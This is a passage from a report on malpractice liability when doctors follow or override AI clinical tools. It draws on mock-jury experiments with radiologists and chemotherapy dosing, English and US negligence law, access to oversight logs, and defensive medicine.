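The antibiotic trial changed prescribing, while the medication alerts mostly produced uninformative reasons, even though both required a reason only from doctors who went against the software. This is most likely because a colleague might read the antibiotic justifications, whereas doctors had no reason to think anyone would read their menu choices in the alerts. The number of alerts must also have mattered. But keeping prompts rare is not enough. In the opioid trial, 525 clinicians triggered only 447 alerts in total, and requiring a justification still had no clear effect.

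Penalties matter more when the advice can be wrong. A doctor who gives in to the antibiotic prompt is usually following good advice, but if the nH Predict allegations are true, an employee who keeps to the 1% target under pressure may send home a patient who can't yet walk.

No one in these settings had to give a reason for following the advice. The field evidence therefore can't show whether reviewers would check AI outputs more carefully if they had to explain their acceptances as well as their overrides.

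## How jurors judge a professional whose disagreement with the AI is on record

If a radiologist misses a bleed on a head scan, a patient who sues has to argue that a competent radiologist would have seen it. If an AI tool marked the bleed and the hospital stored the result, the patient's lawyer can also show the jury that the radiologist dismissed a correct warning. In experiments, mock jurors were much more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed. They were more lenient if the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's finding.

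Most of this evidence comes from online questionnaires about invented cases, and nearly all of it concerns doctors. Researchers use invented cases because most malpractice suits settle privately and the rest take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains.

### A warning that stays in the file

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on their stored images. This could make the radiologist's defence even harder, because a stored mark shows jurors that the AI had pointed out the same spot to the radiologist.

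In Relias Media's *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?*, lawyers who defend emergency doctors describe a similar difficulty with older, rule-based safety prompts. They say the patient's lawyer can present the prompt as the hospital's own standard of care and the doctor as a rogue who ignored it. The defence can reply that prompts are only guidelines. But the doctor may be sued years later, when they no longer remember why they overrode the prompt, and a reason first given in court can sound self-serving.

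### The missed bleed and the missed cancer

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published the main mock-jury experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, and randomly varied what participants read about AI. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants read each of these versions either with or without information about how often the AI was wrong.

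When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants found the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* adds that just over 56% sided with the patient in the bleed case when there was no AI. A correct AI warning raised that figure by about 17 points. When the AI also missed the bleed, the figure fell by only about six points, which could be due to chance, so an AI that makes the same mistake seems to give the radiologist little protection.

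Telling jurors about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. In the version where the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third when participants learned the false omission rate, which is the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI gets everything right, and says they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

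For a radiologist who dismissed a warning, the more relevant figure is the share of warnings that are false, which can be high. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) gives the example of a screening test for a cancer that affects 1% of women. The test detects 90% of the cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, it flags 90 who have cancer and 891 who don't, so about ten in eleven of its warnings are false.

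A radiologist could correctly dismiss hundreds of such flags, and no jury would hear about them because the patients would have no reason to sue. An oversight log might help the defence by showing how many false alarms the radiologist had overridden. None of these experiments tested whether this evidence would sway jurors.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same research group then tested whether the radiologist's working method matters. In the case it describes, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

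In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, they read it without the AI, saw the AI's result, and read it again. Of the 142 mock jurors who read about the single reading, 106 (about 75%) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. Of the 140 who read about the double reading, 74 (53%) did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 points, so the double reading probably helps the radiologist, but the benefit could be modest.

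The 53% is close to the first experiment's figures for a radiologist who had no AI or whose AI also missed the bleed. An independent first reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although comparing separate experiments is risky.

The jurors may have valued the radiologist's independent opinion, or they may simply have given credit for looking twice. An experiment in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the AI's result would separate these explanations. The difference matters to hospitals because an independent first reading might also improve care by protecting the radiologist's judgment from the AI's influence, while a second look added only to satisfy a jury might not.

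Reading twice also takes longer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that each radiology practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. The experiment did not cover cases where a wrong AI result persuades a radiologist to abandon a correct first reading. A log with both readings would then show that the radiologist had found the bleed and later dismissed it, which could look worse to a jury than never having seen it.

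### The same dose with different advice

Treatment decisions provide a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the doctor's action the same and change only the AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a scenario about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

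Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with doctors from four German academic hospitals (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The doctors' views matter because German courts have no lay jury and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
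|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated the doctor 1.22 points lower for giving either dose against the AI's advice than for giving the same dose when the AI recommended it. A 2023 study found the same pattern, but the gap was 0.42 points for both doses, about a third as large. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

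Among the German doctors, the gap was 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose. Their gap for the standard dose was small enough to be due to chance, as was the German public's gap for the nonstandard dose. Medical training evidently doesn't remove the penalty, but other doctors may judge a doctor who follows normal practice less harshly than a jury would.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The jurors' ratings support this, but they also show why the law could discourage doctors from disagreeing with the AI. Jurors rated doctors most favourably when they followed the AI's recommendation to give the standard dose, and least favourably when they rejected that recommendation. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it, because those who rejected it still gave standard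 care.

The ratings measured reasonableness and were not verdicts. Only one of the 16 average ratings fell below the midpoint of the scale, so a lower rating would not necessarily lead a juror to find the doctor liable.

### From a questionnaire to a trial

Mock jurors complete a questionnaire in minutes and never meet one another. By contrast, a radiologist's trial over a missed cancer in Oregon lasted eleven days, according to Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass*, which doesn't mention AI. In a similar trial involving AI, each side could call experts, and the radiologist could explain why the AI's mark looked like a harmless shadow. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that mock jurors hear none of this, and that expert testimony could strengthen or weaken the effect.

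Deliberation could make the AI's warning matter more than the questionnaires suggest. Suppose a court draws twelve jurors at random from people like those in the first experiment. If each has a 73% chance of siding with the patient, about 92% of juries would begin with a majority for the patient, compared with about 39% if each has a 50% chance. If juries then usually follow their initial majority, a 23-point difference among individual jurors would become a difference of about 50 points in verdicts. Judges' instructions and expert evidence could easily change this result, so the calculation shows only that leaving out deliberation doesn't necessarily exaggerate the effect.

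The experiments also involve a patient who came to harm, and Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. In many real cases the patient has to prove this against strong opposition. Both radiology experiments behind the case for double reading used the same brain bleed, so their percentages may not hold for a missed fracture or a wrong drug dose.

Jurors may want to blame the AI as well, but courts can hold only people and organisations liable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a harmful weight-loss plan. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers told them this wasn't allowed, they moved its share to the person using it or to the victim in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers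 counted. The users were not professionals reviewing AI output, but the result is a warning to any doctor who expects jurors to put part of the blame on the software.

### Whether it is negligent to reject a more accurate AI

Lay reactions don't determine what the law requires. Berz argues that under English law a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to follow an AI that is more accurate than the average doctor. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did and whether that opinion is logically defensible. These are the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests, named after the cases that established them, and a judge normally applies them without a jury.

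Part of Berz's argument is statistical. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this particular doctor, and an AI that is better across thousands of patients may be worse for a patient unlike those in its training data. To show that the doctor should have deferred to the AI, the patient would have to show that the AI's advantage held in this case, which Berz thinks will rarely be possible.

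Under Berz's proposed framework, a doctor may still have to justify overriding an AI tool if its use was lawful and suited to the patient, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A good justification might be that the patient falls outside the group the developers designed the tool for, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

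This argument is persuasive about what a court should ask, and it is compatible with the mock-jury results because a radiologist's override can be legally defensible and still make jurors suspicious. It is more reassuring for doctors who record their reasons than for those who don't, because under this framework, departing from an endorsed tool without explanation makes a finding of negligence more likely.

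According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Taskforce's legal statement confirms that existing negligence law applies and that a professional who doesn't exercise appropriate oversight of AI output risks a finding of negligence. But if a doctor reasonably relied on an AI that was wrong, the patient's claim against the doctor may fail. The patient might then have to pursue the developer under product liability law, which doesn't fit software well. Following the AI may therefore be safer for doctors in England too, provided they can show they thought about it.

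American law is also moving from judging doctors by customary practice to judging them by what a reasonable doctor would do. *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* argues that the American Law Institute's new standard could reduce unnecessary tests, because following good clinical guidelines would give doctors some legal protection. If so, a doctor who overrides an AI to follow a guideline should be in a stronger position than one who does so on instinct. The chemotherapy ratings fit this, since doctors who rejected the AI were rated higher when they gave the standard dose.

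The taskforce's statement also covers other professions, and DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, summarises it as leaving liability with the AI's user. The mock-jury experiments above tested only doctors, but an auditor who dismissed an AI's warning about fictitious sales could face much the same problem if the company later collapsed. Investors' lawyers may find the warning in the audit file, though under the documentation rules described earlier, the auditor's written response should be there too. A lawyer who cited a case in a filing after a citation checker had marked it as nonexistent would find that decision much harder to defend, because a judge can look the case up.

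### Whether the other side can obtain the log

In US federal courts, each side can generally demand records that are relevant to the dispute, not legally privileged, and not too burdensome to produce. Most malpractice suits are in state courts, whose rules vary but are often similar. A log showing what an AI found on the patient's scan and what the radiologist did next would usually be relevant. A demand for records of every time the radiologist overrode an AI would be easier to resist because it would involve other patients' private records and much more work.

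Recent decisions about AI documents have mostly concerned companies' internal records. One was the order for nH Predict documents described earlier. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* reports that in September 2026 a Texas appeals court refused a petition from Acclarent in a dispute over redacted parts of documents. The underlying lawsuit concerns TruDi, Acclarent's AI-assisted navigation system for sinus surgery, and the decision didn't determine whether the system had injured anyone. Neither ruling concerned a log of one doctor's decisions, so they show that courts will allow some access to information about how AI products work, but not how they would treat an oversight log.

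US states generally give some protection to hospitals' peer reviews, in which doctors assess each other's work. A hospital may therefore be able to withhold the results of a blind second review of a radiologist's overrides but have to hand over the ordinary log of them. That would be bad for the radiologist if the second review showed that most of the overrides were right.

Deleting the log does not reliably protect a defendant. A US federal court can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party if that party destroyed them to keep them from the other side. Berz describes English cases involving missing records. In one, an employer had not taken the noise measurements required by law, so the court viewed the injured worker's evidence more favourably. In another, the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant, who had no duty to keep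 it.

A hospital that deletes a log after seven months could meet the EU AI Act's future six-month minimum and still lose the radiologist's best evidence before the patient sues.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advises hospitals to keep clear audit trails, record which version of an AI tool was in use, and document any reasons for following or overriding its recommendations. It says patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation than the developer. NHS Resolution's schemes cover such claims, so an English hospital doctor generally has less to lose financially than the mock-jury results might suggest, though the doctor could still face a complaint to the medical regulator.

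### How reviewers may protect themselves

The mock-jury results give radiologists a reason to defer to the AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird told Penn State. But there is little evidence that doctors have become more deferential for this reason. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if their assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from the AI's, but they were describing what might happen rather than what they had done.

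In interviews for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some NHS radiologists who had used an AI tool for chest X-rays said they were slightly wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed only one X-ray. This is the closest evidence of how the fear of liability develops in practice, and it suggests that the fear can fade with experience. But the radiologists were describing their own behaviour, and the paper does not report that any of them had been sued over an override.

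Extra testing is a more likely response where a test is easy to order. A radiologist who thinks the AI's mark is a harmless shadow can recommend another scan without dismissing or endorsing the warning. The legally safest habit might be to follow up anything that either the radiologist or the AI noticed. In Berz's screening example, that would mean calling back about ten healthy women for every one with cancer. Baird says that such follow-up causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

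Doctors report practising defensively even without AI. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, found that the most common defensive practices included ordering more imaging, asking for other specialists' opinions more often and documenting more. It also cites an estimate that about three quarters of doctors worldwide practise some form of defensive medicine. Sánchez calls the idea that AI adds to defensive practice plausible but untested.

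Lawyers openly recommend responding with more documentation. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Unlike most of the systems described earlier, this would require a reason for accepting an output as well as for rejecting one. It could encourage real checking, or doctors could simply paste a standard paragraph into every note. The records of drug alerts suggest that pasting is likely if nobody reads the reasons until a patient sues.

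Hospitals could also adopt independent first readings because mock jurors reward them, or avoid tools that leave a permanent record. Both are predictions from the incentives, not observed trends. Avoiding AI is also risky, because a radiologist could be criticised for not using a system that is effective at finding tumours, according to the taskforce's statement. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that some doctors would rather change the law. A shield that covered only doctors who followed the AI would make disagreeing with it even riskier by comparison, whereas one that also covered reasoned overrides would leave doctors freer to use their own judgment.
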